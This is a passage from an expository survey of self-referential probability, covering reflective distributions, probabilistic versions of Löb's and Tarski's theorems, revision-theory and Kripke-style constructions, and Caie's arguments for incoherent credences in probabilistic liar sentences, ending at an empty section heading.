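- P(φ) lies strictly between a − ε and b + ε. Outer reflection then gives the quoted sentence probability 1. Applying outer reflection again, to the quoted sentence itself, gives probability 1 to the claim that its probability is above 1 − ε.
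- P(φ) lies outside that range. It is then below a or above b, so by outer reflection the "if" part has probability 0.

This is an infinite list of separate sentences, but inner reflection should be a single sentence about all φ. P is concentrated on nonstandard theories, where "all φ" also covers elements that do not code any actual sentence, so the single sentence does not follow from the list.

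Christiano reportedly had a proof that the general statement cannot have probability 1 when ε is small enough, but the surviving discussion gives only a sketch. The proof would build a liar sentence from a function that moves every point by at least some fixed distance and is Lipschitz, meaning it never stretches distances by more than some fixed factor. Brouwer's theorem rules out such a function from a finite-dimensional cube to itself. Infinitely many sentences give the cube infinitely many dimensions, and then such a function can exist if distance means the largest disagreement about any sentence. That is the relevant distance when one ε has to work for every sentence. The sketch came with a warning that it might refute only a slightly stronger principle, so I would not treat the question as settled.

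Another suggestion was to let ε depend on φ. ε would have to be very small for the liar sentence, and nobody in the discussion had a good rule for choosing it.

### Löb's theorem for probabilities

Löb's theorem is the usual obstacle to self-trust. Its proof needs only three facts about provability, and Maurmann's *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* gives a probabilistic counterpart for each.

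| Provability in T | Probability under P |
| --- | --- |
| If T proves A, then T proves that A is provable. | If T proves A, then P(A) = 1. |
| T proves: if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable. | If P(A) > a, then P(⌜A⌝) > a has probability 1. |
| T proves: if A → B and A are provable, so is B. | If P(A → B) > 1 − ε and P(A) > 1 − δ, then P(B) > 1 − ε − δ. |

Maurmann's attempted proof nevertheless fails, because the second fact holds for "greater than a" but not for "at least a", and the argument requires both.

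The most direct analogue of Löb's theorem has a simple counterexample. Let b be a rational number strictly between 0 and 1. The sentence 0 = 1 has probability 0, so by outer reflection P(⌜0 = 1⌝) < 1 − b has probability 1. The conditional "if P(⌜0 = 1⌝) ≥ 1 − b, then 0 = 1" therefore also has probability 1. If Löb's theorem carried over, 0 = 1 would have probability 1. If we replace "has probability at least 1 − b" with "is provable", the conditional means that T is consistent, which T cannot prove.

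The example extends to a limited form of self-trust. For every sentence φ, the conditional "if P(⌜φ⌝) ≥ 1 − b, then φ" has probability at least 1 − b. If P(φ) is below 1 − b, outer reflection gives the "if" part probability 0, so the conditional has probability 1. Otherwise φ has probability at least 1 − b, and so does the conditional, because φ implies it.

So P largely avoids the difficulty from Löb's theorem for individual sentences, but not for general statements. Stating "Every sentence with probability at least 1 − b is true" would require a truth predicate for L′. Inner requires only the symbol P, but it has probability 0 whenever Coh has probability 1.

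### Is P definable?

tickli, who suspected the draft of moving the problem into a metalanguage, also complained that it does not show P to be definable in the original language. Tarski's theorem is about definability, so the complaint deserves a proper answer.

No program can compute a coherent P, even roughly. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* noted that a computable function cannot give every theorem of PA a value above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a value below 1/2. Suppose f did this with rational values, and let D be a sentence equivalent to "f(⌜D⌝) is at most 1/2". PA can verify the output of any computation that halts. If f(⌜D⌝) is at most 1/2, then PA proves D, so f(⌜D⌝) should be above 1/2. If f(⌜D⌝) is above 1/2, then PA refutes D, so f(⌜D⌝) should be below 1/2. No program can approximate a coherent P to within 1/4, because it would give us such an f.

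Definability is a much weaker requirement than computability. With T taken to be PA, the following argument gives a reflective P that is limit-computable, meaning a program can make successive guesses at each digit of P(φ) and will change its guess only finitely many times.

1. **Finite precision reveals every violation.** If a function gives a theorem a value below 1, or breaks one of the equations for coherence, good enough approximations to finitely many values will show it. The same is true if P(φ) is strictly between a and b while the sentence a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b has probability below 1.
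2. **A series of questions picks out one distribution.** List the sentences as φ₁, φ₂, and so on, and first ask whether some reflective distribution has P(φ₁) ≤ 1/2. If so, keep only the distributions with P(φ₁) in the lower half of the range, and otherwise keep those in the upper half. Later questions keep halving the range for φ₁ and do the same for every other sentence, always among the distributions that remain.
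3. **A program can discover every "no".** Each question asks about a compact set of assignments. If none of them is reflective, then finitely many violations of the kind in step 1 are enough to exclude them all, and a search will find these violations. No finite search can confirm a "yes".
4. **The guesses settle.** The program assumes "yes" until it finds a refutation. Once the answers to the earlier questions have settled, it changes its answer to the next one at most once. The final answers determine a single reflective P.

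Step 1 depends on open intervals and inexact reflection, the two features that made the fixed-point proof work. Closed intervals would require recognising that P(φ) is exactly a, and exact reflection would require recognising that some probability is exactly 1, neither of which is possible with finite precision.

The argument also shows why the existence of P does not depend on the axiom of choice, which a commenter on the draft proved differently. By compactness, a reflective P exists if and only if a certain search never succeeds. The claim that the search never succeeds is a statement of arithmetic, and set theory with the axiom of choice proves the same statements of arithmetic as set theory without it.

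"The guess stays the same from some stage onwards" is an arithmetical condition, so an arithmetical formula defines this P. But T has no axiom linking the symbol P to that formula. P assigns probability 1 to the correct interval statements when they are written with the symbol, but it may assign the wrong probabilities to the same statements when they are written with the formula.

When T is as strong as set theory, *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* closes this gap by constructing a formula for which reflection holds directly. This answers tickli's complaint, but it also means that P assigns probability 1 to a false sentence of the original language. Let G′ be equivalent to "the formula assigns G′ a value below 1". By the usual argument, G′ has probability 1. Since the formula defines P, it assigns G′ the value 1, so G′ is false. If a separate symbol were used instead of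 a definition, such errors could be confined to sentences containing that symbol.

### Distributions tied to the ordinary numbers

No definable distribution gets all of arithmetic right, and *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) explains why. The paper starts from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's two demands of a logic of scientific evidence, that its language be able to express scientific hypotheses and that its probabilities be accessible, ideally computable.

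In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed a framework for assigning probabilities to sentences in a language that contains arithmetic, with its usual meaning fixed, plus empirical symbols for claims such as "the fiftieth observed individual is a white swan". The distribution assigns probability 1 to every true arithmetical sentence and 0 to every false one. No arithmetical formula can define such a distribution, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem forbids.

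Mercier and colleagues trace the trouble to Gaifman's condition, which requires the probability of "there is an x such that ψ(x)" to be the limit of the probabilities of "ψ(0) or … or ψ(n)" as n grows. Suppose a coherent distribution meets this condition and gives every theorem of PA probability 1. PA correctly settles every sentence without quantifiers, so each of these has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If every ψ(n) has the right probability, Gaifman's condition gives "there is an x such that ψ(x)" the right probability too. Adding quantifiers one by one shows that probability coincides with truth for every arithmetical sentence.

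Gaifman and Snir knew about the problem and proposed calling a distribution definable if a formula defines its values for quantifier-free empirical sentences, since these values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out the arithmetical sentences that were the reason for choosing a rich language.

Reflective distributions break Gaifman's condition for sentences about P, which is another way of saying that they exclude the ordinary numbers. They can still satisfy the condition for arithmetical sentences. However, no arithmetical formula can define a distribution that gives every arithmetical truth probability 1. The distribution built earlier from T₀, the sentences common to all standard theories, gives them all probability 1, so it has no arithmetical definition. The limit-computable P has one, so it must give some arithmetical truth a probability below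 1.

Without Gaifman's condition, Mercier and colleagues also obtain limit-computable distributions, though not reflective ones. They go through the sentences in order, adding each one unless the theory so far refutes it, and then take weighted averages of several theories completed this way. They prove that one cannot improve on this by approximating every probability from below, or every one from above. Approximating every probability from below would make P computable, because a lower bound on the probability of "not φ" gives an upper bound on that of φ.

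They regard limit-computable probabilities as practically useless because one never knows how close the current guess is. That seems right for anyone who wants to calculate with P, but it does not count against the reply to tickli, which needs only a definition.

### What is left of Tarski's theorem

According to Soares's walkthrough, the draft ends with the claim that Tarski's result arises, in a sense, only because complete certainty requires infinite precision. This fairly describes the liar argument, which no longer leads to a contradiction once P is allowed an infinitesimal error about its own values.

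The claim is misleading about undefinability, which does not depend on precision. Suppose an arithmetical formula defined a function that was above 1/2 for every true sentence of arithmetic and below 1/2 for every false one. Then "has a value above 1/2" would define arithmetical truth. Tarski's theorem therefore rules out even this crude approximation to truth.

P's description of its own values is off by an infinitesimal, but the gap between probability and truth can be much larger. G has probability 1 yet is false when the symbol P stands for the actual function over the ordinary numbers. Christiano called the system a definition of truth rather than of beliefs, and MIRI announced it as apparently the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning. "Definition of truth" seems too strong for a function that can give a false sentence probability 1.

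## Type-free probability in philosophical logic

Philosophical logicians came to self-referential probability from theories of truth, some of them several years before Christiano and his co-authors came to it from computer science. The logicians adapted existing treatments of the liar paradox, mainly the revision theory and Kripke's construction, and the resulting theories have much the same strengths and weaknesses as the originals.

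### How often a sentence is true

Leitgeb (2008), in *On the Probabilistic Convention T*, proposed replacing the T-schema with a condition on probabilities. For every sentence φ,

P(True(⌜φ⌝)) = P(φ).

Probabilistic Convention T requires φ and "φ is true" to be equally probable, even where they are not equivalent. The language has a truth predicate but does not yet have a symbol for probability. The liar sentence L is equivalent to the negation of True(⌜L⌝), so under the convention P(L) = 1 − P(True(⌜L⌝)) = 1 − P(L), and P(L) must be 1/2.

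Leitgeb used the revision theory of truth, which repeatedly revises a guess about which sentences are true, to show that some probability function satisfies the convention. This function gives each sentence a probability equal to the long-run share of revision stages at which it holds.

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does L hold? | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
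| Share of stages so far | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/2 |

The share converges to 1/2. The convention holds in general because "φ is true" holds at a stage exactly when φ held at the stage before. Over the first n stages, the number of stages where φ holds and the number where "φ is true" holds therefore differ by at most one, so their shares differ by at most 1/n.

Sentences of ordinary arithmetic have probability 0 or 1, because the numbers stay the same throughout the sequence. Only sentences about truth can have intermediate values. In *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2018) therefore treat the probabilities as a replacement for truth values, not as degrees of belief. They suggest that a person's degrees of belief should be weighted averages of these probabilities.

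Some shares never converge. A sentence can in effect identify the current stage, because at stage n one can apply "true" to 0 = 0 at most n times and still get a sentence that holds. One can therefore write a sentence whose truth value changes only at stages 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Each run of equal values is twice as long as everything before it, so the share keeps rising to at least 2/3 and falling to at most 1/3.

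Leitgeb handled such cases with a Banach limit, a rule that gives every bounded sequence a value, agrees with the ordinary limit where there is one, and gives the same value if we delete the first term. The last property, called shift-invariance, preserves the convention. There are many Banach limits, and they can assign different probabilities to a sentence like the one above, so its probability depends partly on which one we choose.

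### The conflict with infinite additivity

Shift-invariance gives all stages the same weight, which must be 0, so countable additivity fails, as it does for shares of the natural numbers.

McGee's sentence M shows the effect on sentences. M is equivalent to "for some n, M with n applications of 'true' is not true". At stage k, only the first k applications of "true" to M have become true, so M holds at every finite stage and P(M) = 1. For any particular n, the sentence with n applications fails only at the first n stages, so the probability that it fails is 0. The claim that at least one of these sentences fails therefore has probability 1, although each of them has probability 0 of failing. The reflective distribution has the same defect, as *How to express self-referential probability* points out.

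The finite stages also give some plainly true sentences the wrong probability. For example, "0 = 0 remains true however many times one applies 'true' to it" fails at every finite stage, so its probability is 0, but it holds from stage ω onwards. Campbell-Moore and colleagues therefore extended the account to infinite ordinals.

Past stage ω, they can no longer average over the first n stages, so they take finite samples from all the stages below some large ordinal, calculate the share in each sample, and combine the results with an ultrafilter. An ultrafilter classifies every collection of samples as large or small. Exactly one of a collection and its complement is large, any collection containing a large one is large, and the overlap of two large collections is large. A sentence has probability r if, for every n, the samples whose share is within 1/n of r form a large collection.

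The probabilities depend on the choice of ultrafilter. One that favoured samples of even-numbered stages would give the liar probability 1. To rule this out, one can require that, for every k, the samples consisting of unbroken runs of more than k stages form a large collection. Within such a run, the counts for φ and "φ is true" differ by at most one, so the convention holds again. If the ultrafilter also excludes early stages, a sentence that eventually repeats the pattern true, true, false has probability 2/3.

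In a variant, probabilities can include infinitesimals. Every stage can then have the same infinitesimal weight, and the weights add up correctly over any family of disjoint sets of stages, even an uncountable one. But the convention then fails by an infinitesimal amount. If the first guess is that nothing is true, 0 = 0 holds at every stage, while "0 = 0 is true" fails at stage 0, so their probabilities differ by the weight of that stage.

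| | Real-valued version | Version with infinitesimals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilistic Convention T | exact | correct up to an infinitesimal |
| Additivity | finite only | for families of any size |
| Sentence that holds at a single stage | probability 0 | positive infinitesimal probability |

Rounding each value in the second version to the nearest real number gives the first version. This construction provides either an exact convention or infinite additivity, but not both.

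### Frequencies for sentences about probability

A language needs a symbol for the probability function P if it is to include sentences about their own probability. Leitgeb began to develop a revision theory for such a language in 2012. One version in Campbell-Moore's thesis extends the idea by setting a sentence's probability at each stage to the share of earlier stages at which the sentence was true.

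This rule makes the probabilistic liars concrete. Let G be equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 0.3 and have initial probability 0. G then holds at stage 0, so its share is 1. It fails at the next three stages, and the share falls to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Since 1/4 is below 0.3, G holds again and the share rises to 2/5. Because G holds whenever its share is below 0.3 and fails otherwise, the share converges to 0.3, the value that open-interval reflection requires.

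With threshold 1 instead of 0.3, the shares are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. They approach 1 but stay below it after the first stage. This fits Fallenstein's suggestion that the infinitesimals in the reflective distribution describe a process of approximation.

The revision theory keeps classical logic and the usual laws of probability, but it produces an endless sequence of interpretations. Campbell-Moore acknowledges that singling out any one of them as correct is problematic.

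### Kripke's construction with possible worlds

*How to express self-referential probability* instead builds a single interpretation by adding probabilities to Kripke's construction. It starts with a set of possible worlds. Each world has a classical model, whose natural numbers are standard, for the sentences that mention neither truth nor probability. Each world also has a probability measure over the set of worlds, which represents the beliefs of an agent in that world.

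For example, an urn contains 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. There are three worlds, one for each colour. In the yellow world, the agent is certain of being in that world. In the blue and red worlds, the agent gives each of those two worlds probability 1/2.

Sentences get truth values in stages by Kripke's rules, applied at each world separately. "The probability of φ is at least r" follows a new rule:

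- it becomes true at a world if that world's measure gives a total of at least r to the worlds where φ is already true;
- it becomes false if the measure gives more than 1 − r to the worlds where φ is already false;
- otherwise it stays undefined.

Suppose an agent gives probability 1/3 to each of three worlds, and φ is true in the first, false in the second and undefined in the third. Then "the probability of φ is at least 0.3" is true, and "the probability of φ is at least 0.7" is false. "The probability of φ is at least 0.5" is undefined, because its truth depends on the third world. The process of assigning truth values is monotone, so it reaches a fixed point. If φ is still undefined in the third world at that point, its probability is the range from 1/3 to 2/3.

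A grounded sentence has a single probability. The liar L is undefined in every world, so its probability is the range from 0 to 1. The same is true of π, the sentence equivalent to "my credence in π is not at least 1/2". "0 = 0 or L" has probability 1, but "L or not L", a theorem of classical logic, has the range from 0 to 1, as does "L and not L". The lower and upper ends of these ranges still obey generalised laws of probability suited to non-classical logics, but an agent who must be certain of every classical theorem cannot have such probabilities.

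The construction has the advantage of keeping the standard natural numbers. If the measures over worlds are countably additive, both endpoints of every probability range satisfy Gaifman's condition, which requires the probability of "there is an n such that φ(n)" to be the supremum of the probabilities of finite disjunctions of its instances. Reflective distributions do not satisfy this condition.

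The final step closes off the interpretation, giving the language a classical model in which the truth and probability predicates do not apply in undefined cases. The paper gives axioms for these models that combine KF, including the axiom that no sentence and its negation are both true, with laws for probability. One rule lets us infer that ψ is at least as probable as φ when "if φ is true, then ψ is true" is a theorem.

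With the ω-rule added, the system is sound and complete, meaning that a sentence is derivable exactly when it is true in every model of this kind. The ω-rule is needed to exclude nonstandard numbers, but it has infinitely many premises, so nobody could write out in full a derivation that uses it. This completeness result does not provide a procedure for finding everything that follows from the axioms.

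### Introspection with a truth predicate

Introspection conflicts with the probability laws, and the philosopher Michael Caie has used this conflict to argue against those laws. Campbell-Moore instead blames the usual formulation of introspection. In "if P(⌜φ⌝) ≥ r, then it is certain that P(⌜φ⌝) ≥ r", the same claim appears first as an assertion and then inside quotation marks. Moving from one to the other is the job of a truth predicate, and the liar shows that this step is not always safe. The repaired principle makes the step explicit:

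True(⌜P(⌜φ⌝) ≥ r⌝) → P(⌜P(⌜φ⌝) ≥ r⌝) = 1,

with a matching principle for the negation of P(⌜φ⌝) ≥ r. Stern had recommended the same approach for principles about necessity. Both principles hold at every fixed point if, in each world, the agent is certain of having the measure that they actually have, as in the urn example.

The sentence π shows how the repair works. The lower end of its range is 0, so the statement "it is not the case that P(⌜π⌝) ≥ 1/2" holds in the classical model. The usual principle would then require certainty about this statement, which leads to the contradiction. But the statement is undefined at the fixed point, so the truth predicate does not apply to it, and the repaired principle does not require certainty about it.

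A theorem in Campbell-Moore's thesis supports this diagnosis. It shows that if we treat probability as an operator and replace "the probability of φ" throughout the language with "the probability that φ is true", every sentence keeps its status in the least fixed point. All self-reference then uses the truth predicate, so the paradoxes of probability reduce to paradoxes of truth.

| | Truth-based introspection | Open-interval reflection |
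| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of π | anything from 0 to 1 | exactly 1/2 |
| "π or not π" | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Knowledge of one's own credence in π | none | certainty that it is within any given margin of 1/2 |
| Exact values for ordinary sentences | certain | certainty not required |
| Ordinary numbers | kept | excluded |

Campbell-Moore concludes that introspection and the probability laws are compatible. This seems too strong for the Kleene version, because that version gives up some of the laws for exactly the sentences that caused the conflict. Open-interval reflection keeps all the laws but requires nonstandard numbers.

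Neither approach makes an agent certain of its own introspection principle. A reflective distribution gives probability 0 to the claim that it is both coherent and reflective. In the Kripke-style models, the repaired principle holds for π, but that instance of the principle is undefined at the fixed point, so its probability is given only as the range from 0 to 1.

### Sets of probability functions

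Campbell-Moore's thesis also develops a version based on supervaluations, which restores certainty about classical theorems. This version replaces ranges with sets of probability functions, each of which obeys the usual laws.

Given a probability function p, one can interpret the symbol P as p, work out which sentences hold in each world, and use the agent's measure over worlds to calculate new probabilities. A set of functions is stable if applying this step to each of its members produces the same set. The step is monotone on sets, so a stable set always exists, even when no single function is stable.

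If an agent is certain of being in the one actual world and p(π) is at least 1/2, then π is false and its new probability is 0. If p(π) is below 1/2, the new probability is 1. No single value is stable, but the set {0, 1} is, because each value leads to the other. In the handstand example, where you will succeed if and only if your credence in success is at least 1/2, the sets {0}, {1} and {0, 1} are all stable.

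Campbell-Moore connects self-reference to imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's opinions by a set of probability functions. Philosophers usually defend imprecision by pointing out that evidence can be vague or that real people do not have numerically exact credences. Campbell-Moore offers a different argument, that imprecise probabilities can allow a stable opinion about the self-referential sentence π when precise ones often do not.

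Many philosophers require the set to be convex, but {0, 1} is not. Adding the values between 0 and 1 would make it convex, but no value of p(π) leads to 1/2, so the larger set would contain functions that none of its members supports. Open-interval reflection avoids this problem because it makes 1/2 stable.

Campbell-Moore reports Jack Spencer's objection that if an agent's state of mind is the whole set of probabilities, an introspective agent should be able to recognise this. The language would then need sentences about sets of probabilities, and the conflict with introspection would return. The thesis leaves this problem open. It is a serious problem because the language as it stands cannot describe the imprecise states that the theory attributes to agents.

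### Axioms for subjective probability

Cieśliński and colleagues start from axioms and look for the basic laws of rational credence in a language that can express claims about it. They keep classical logic and leave out the truth predicate. Their basic system, RKf, adds the following principles to a theory of the rational numbers that includes PA.

- Every sentence has exactly one probability, which lies between 0 and 1.
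- A mathematical sentence that does not mention probability has probability 1 if and only if it holds.
- P(φ or ψ) is at least as large as P(φ) and P(ψ).
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) − P(φ and ψ).
- P(not φ) = 1 − P(φ).
- If φ is a theorem, one may infer that φ has probability 1.

A stronger system, RKσ, uses the real numbers and adds Gaifman's condition, a form of countable additivity.

These systems resemble the Friedman–Sheard theory, FS, with "has probability 1" in place of "is true". In RKσ, this predicate meets all of McGee's conditions. It meets the condition on "for every n" because countable additivity implies that if each φ(n) has probability 1, then so does "for every n, φ(n)". RKσ is therefore ω-inconsistent, although its purely mathematical theorems are correct. Cieśliński and colleagues consider ω-inconsistency almost as bad as ordinary inconsistency and reject RKσ as a framework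 for epistemology.

RKf has a model with the ordinary numbers, built from the finite stages of the revision theory. The construction starts with the guess that nothing is true and collects the sentences that hold at every finite stage from some point on. It then extends this collection to a complete consistent theory and assigns probability 1 to the sentences in that theory and 0 to all others.

So RKf is consistent, and it proves no new theorems of ordinary mathematics. But all the probabilities in the model are 0 or 1, so the axioms don't require anyone to be uncertain about a liar sentence. Probabilistic Convention T and open-interval reflection, by contrast, both require intermediate values.

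RKf nevertheless excludes many attractive additions, including most introspection principles and the general statement that all of a theory's own theorems have probability 1. A theory that extends RKf and keeps the rule for theorems can prove each instance of this statement separately. But if it proved the general statement, it would prove that 0 = 1 has probability 1 if 0 = 1 is provable. Since it also proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0, it would prove its own consistency, which a consistent theory cannot do by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

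RKf also conflicts with van Fraassen's reflection principle, even when the present and future credences are the same. In this case, the principle requires that the probability of φ, given that φ has probability a, is a, or P(φ | P(⌜φ⌝) = a) = a. Van Fraassen considered this part of the principle uncontroversial, but Cieśliński and colleagues show that it is inconsistent as an axiom, using a sentence G that is equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1.

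1. Suppose that P(⌜G⌝) = 1 has positive probability. By the principle, the probability of G given P(⌜G⌝) = 1 is 1. But G is false if P(⌜G⌝) = 1, so this conditional probability is 0, a contradiction.
2. The theory therefore proves that P(⌜G⌝) = 1 has probability 0. That sentence is equivalent to "not G", so the theory also proves that G has probability 1.
3. By the rule for theorems, P(⌜G⌝) = 1 has probability 1, which contradicts line 2.

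The version published in 2023 adds a consequence for credences over time. If someone satisfies both RKf and van Fraassen's full principle, and their credences stay the same overnight, they cannot have been certain beforehand that this would happen. Such certainty seems reasonable when no new evidence is due, so the result counts against the principle.

The reflective distribution of Christiano and his co-authors satisfies an approximate version of van Fraassen's principle. Let a and b be rational numbers other than P(φ). If P(φ) lies between them, the sentence a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b has probability 1, so conditioning on it leaves the probability of φ unchanged and therefore between a and b. If P(φ) lies outside the interval, the sentence has probability 0 and the conditional probability is undefined. The principle thus holds for all intervals except those with P(φ) as an endpoint. The inconsistency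 proof does not apply because the principle is not an axiom here.

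## Whether self-referential beliefs should obey the probability axioms

Most responses to the conflict between introspection and the laws of probability weaken introspection. In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie instead argues that a rational person's credences in a probabilistic liar may have to break those laws. One of his arguments relies on the conflict with introspection. The other is that the reasoning used in standard defences of the laws supports breaking them in such cases.

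### The standard argument from accuracy

Probabilism is the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability. One argument for it starts from the idea that credences should be as close to the truth as possible. If a true sentence has the value 1 and a false one has the value 0, the inaccuracy of a person's credences in a set of sentences is the average squared difference between each credence and the sentence's truth value.

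*Paradox and Belief* (Caie 2011) explains the theorem on which the argument rests. For any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth in every possible world. For example, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain have an inaccuracy of 0.26 whether or not it rains, while credences of 0.5 in each have an inaccuracy of 0.25.

### Caie's argument

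Let π again be equivalent to "my credence in π is below 1/2". Campbell-Moore presents the argument as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Rational credences minimise inaccuracy.
2. A person's credence in π settles whether π is true. A credence below 1/2 makes it true, and any other credence makes it false.
3. One should therefore score credences only in the world that would be actual if the person had them.
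4. Scored this way, the best credences in π and "not π" break the laws of probability.

The third premise is the controversial one. Under it, adopting a credence is an act to be judged by its results, as in decision theory.

To check the conclusion, let x be the credence in π and y the credence in "not π".

- If x < 1/2, then π is true and the inaccuracy is ((1 − x)² + y²)/2. This is always more than 1/8.
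- If x ≥ 1/2, then π is false and the inaccuracy is (x² + (1 − y)²)/2. Its lowest value is exactly 1/8, at x = 1/2 and y = 1.

| Credence in π | Credence in "not π" | Is π true? | Inaccuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | yes | 0.49 |
| 0.49 | 0 | yes | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | no | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 |

The best credences are 0.5 and 1, which add up to 1.5. The best coherent ones are 0.5 and 0.5, with twice the inaccuracy.

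This is consistent with the theorem, which says that some coherent credences are more accurate than 0.5 and 1 in every world. For example, 0.25 and 0.75 would be more accurate whether π was true or false, provided its truth value stayed fixed. But a credence of 0.25 makes π true, so moving to it would raise the inaccuracy from 0.125 to about 0.56. The theorem allows this increase because it only compares credences within the same world, and the move changes the truth value of π.

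The result also holds for measures that don't square the differences. Campbell-Moore reports an unpublished proof by Caie that the same credences are best under any measure that depends only on each credence's distance from the truth value and improves as that distance shrinks.

### The betting version

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone considers individually fair but that together guarantee them a loss. The usual argument assumes that a person with credence x in φ will buy or sell, for $x, a bet that pays $1 if φ is true. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would then pay $1.20 for two bets that return exactly $1. Coherent credences prevent such losses as long as they do not affect the outcomes of the bets.

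Any credence in π exposes you to a loss. If your credence is at least 1/2, π is false, and you lose the 50 cents or more that you paid for a bet on it. If your credence is below 1/2, π is true, and you must pay out $1 on a bet that you sold for less than 50 cents. Caie therefore proposed that people who cannot avoid considering some losing bets fair should minimise their possible loss.

For single $1 bets on π and "not π", this gives the same answer as before. A credence of 1/2 in π limits the loss on the first bet to 50 cents. "Not π" is then true, so with a credence of 1 in it you lose nothing on the second bet. With the coherent credences 0.5 and 0.5, you could lose 50 cents on either bet.

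However, the answer depends on which bets count. Someone with credences 0.5 and 1 would pay $1.50 for both bets and get back $1, while someone with 0.5 and 0.5 would break even. Campbell-Moore proves that no credences minimise the loss on π, on "not π" and on the pair at once. Minimising the average loss on single bets favours Caie's credences. Minimising the largest loss on a single bet also permits 0.5 and 0.5, because the largest loss is 50 cents in both cases. Campbell-Moore prefers the average, since the other rule does not count an avoidable loss on the second bet. The betting version is therefore weaker than the accuracy version, and according to Campbell-Moore, Caie does not think Dutch book arguments have normative force.

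### A parallel dispute about calibration

Van Fraassen gave another argument for probabilism, based on calibration. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, illustrates it with a pack of cards. If you have credence 1/4 in each card's being a diamond, you are calibrated, because a quarter of those claims are true. If you have a credence about only one card, the test is whether adding similar claims could make your credence match the frequency of truths. Van Fraassen held that credences are irrational if you can tell in advance that they would fail this test.

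Caie showed that any credence in a sentence like π fails the test. Any sentence similar to π must also be true exactly when your credence in it is below 1/2, and you must have the same credence in all such sentences. So either your credence is below 1/2 and they are all true, or it is at least 1/2 and they are all false. The test would therefore make anyone with a credence in π irrational.

Mahtani suggests judging a set of credences without considering whose they are. The sentence "S has no beliefs" is consistent, and other people can truly believe it, although S cannot. Similarly, your credences in π and related sentences could match the frequencies if they belonged to someone else. In a comment on the post, Caie called this the best way to save van Fraassen's argument, but found it hard to see why such a match would matter unless the person should aim for it.

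### What else the rule would require

Campbell-Moore's main objection to Caie's accuracy rule is that it requires much more than incoherence about π. A suitable choice of self-referential sentence can make the rule require almost any credences that are not too far from the truth.

- **Negative credences.** Take a sentence equivalent to "my credence in this sentence is above −1/4 and below 1/2". A credence of exactly −1/4 makes it false, with a squared error of 1/16. Any credence from 0 to 1 has a squared error of at least 1/4. One can simply stipulate that credences lie between 0 and 1, but considerations of accuracy no longer justify this.
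- **Different credences in equivalent sentences.** If we score π together with "π or π", the best credences are 1/2 in π and 0 in "π or π". Campbell-Moore credits this observation to Benja Fallenstein.
- **Failures of introspection.** Take a sentence equivalent to "my credence in this sentence is at most 1/2". The best credence in it is 1/2, which makes it true. The person's credence is therefore at most 1/2, but they are only 50% confident that it is.

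Someone who already accepts incoherent credences in π might tolerate the first two. The third is more awkward for Caie, because the conflict with introspection was one of his reasons for giving up the probability laws. Giving them up seems to help with π, since a person with Caie's credences has credence 1/2 in π and is certain that this credence is at least 1/2. But changing "below" to "at most" makes introspection fail again.

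The rule's result also depends on the measure of inaccuracy. Let D be equivalent to "either my credence in D is at most 0.5, or it is at most 0.6 and my credence in 'not D' is at least 0.2". D is true in both rows below.

| Credences in D and "not D" | Average squared difference | Average absolute difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Each row is the best possible by one of the measures. The standard accuracy argument avoids this problem because a wide range of measures all lead to the laws of probability. The average absolute difference equals the average loss on single $1 bets, so for D the betting version of the rule disagrees with the accuracy version that uses squared differences.

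Caie has since become more doubtful about the first premise. In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie compares the view that rational credences are those that best promote accuracy with consequentialist theories in ethics. Both have implausible implications, and Caie thinks it unclear whether these are counterexamples or surprising discoveries. Caie's more general objection is that people often cannot conceive of all the ways accuracy might depend on their credences, which leaves the expected accuracy of their options undefined. The view then permits every credence, forbids every credence or gives no verdict, even where some credences are clearly more reasonable than others.

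### Judging from one's current credences

Campbell-Moore follows the philosophers Konek and Levinstein in distinguishing how accurate credences would be if one adopted them from how accurate they appear from one's current standpoint. Konek and Levinstein argue that credences are valuable for fitting the world, not for making the world fit them.

Suppose your current credences are 1/3 in π and 2/3 in "not π". You could then decide which credences would be most accurate in three ways.

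| How to score the alternatives | Best credences in π and "not π" |
| --- | --- |
| In the world that adopting them would bring about | 1/2 and 1 |
| By expected inaccuracy, with your current credences as weights | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| In the world that your current credences bring about | 1 and 0 |

The first row is Caie's rule. The second allows any coherent credences, which Campbell-Moore considers too lenient. It would allow someone to be certain that a coin landed tails and also certain that she is certain it landed heads.

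Campbell-Moore prefers the third option. If you know your own credences, you know that π is true, so a credence of 1 looks best. This approach keeps the laws of probability, but each change in credence reverses the truth value of π, so the best credences alternate forever, as in the revision theory. Only ranges or sets of probabilities are stable. Bowen (2021) similarly recommends suspending judgment about the probabilistic liar and representing that attitude with imprecise credences.

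Campbell-Moore's reply to the betting version is that people should not bet on such sentences at odds that match their credences. If your credence in π is 0 and you know this, you know that π is true and should pay up to $1 for a bet on it. Credences and betting odds should also differ in other cases, such as when the bookmaker knows more than you do. This reply is convincing unless you define credences as betting odds. It removes the guaranteed loss but leaves open what credence you should have in π.

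### Refusing to believe that one is an anti-expert

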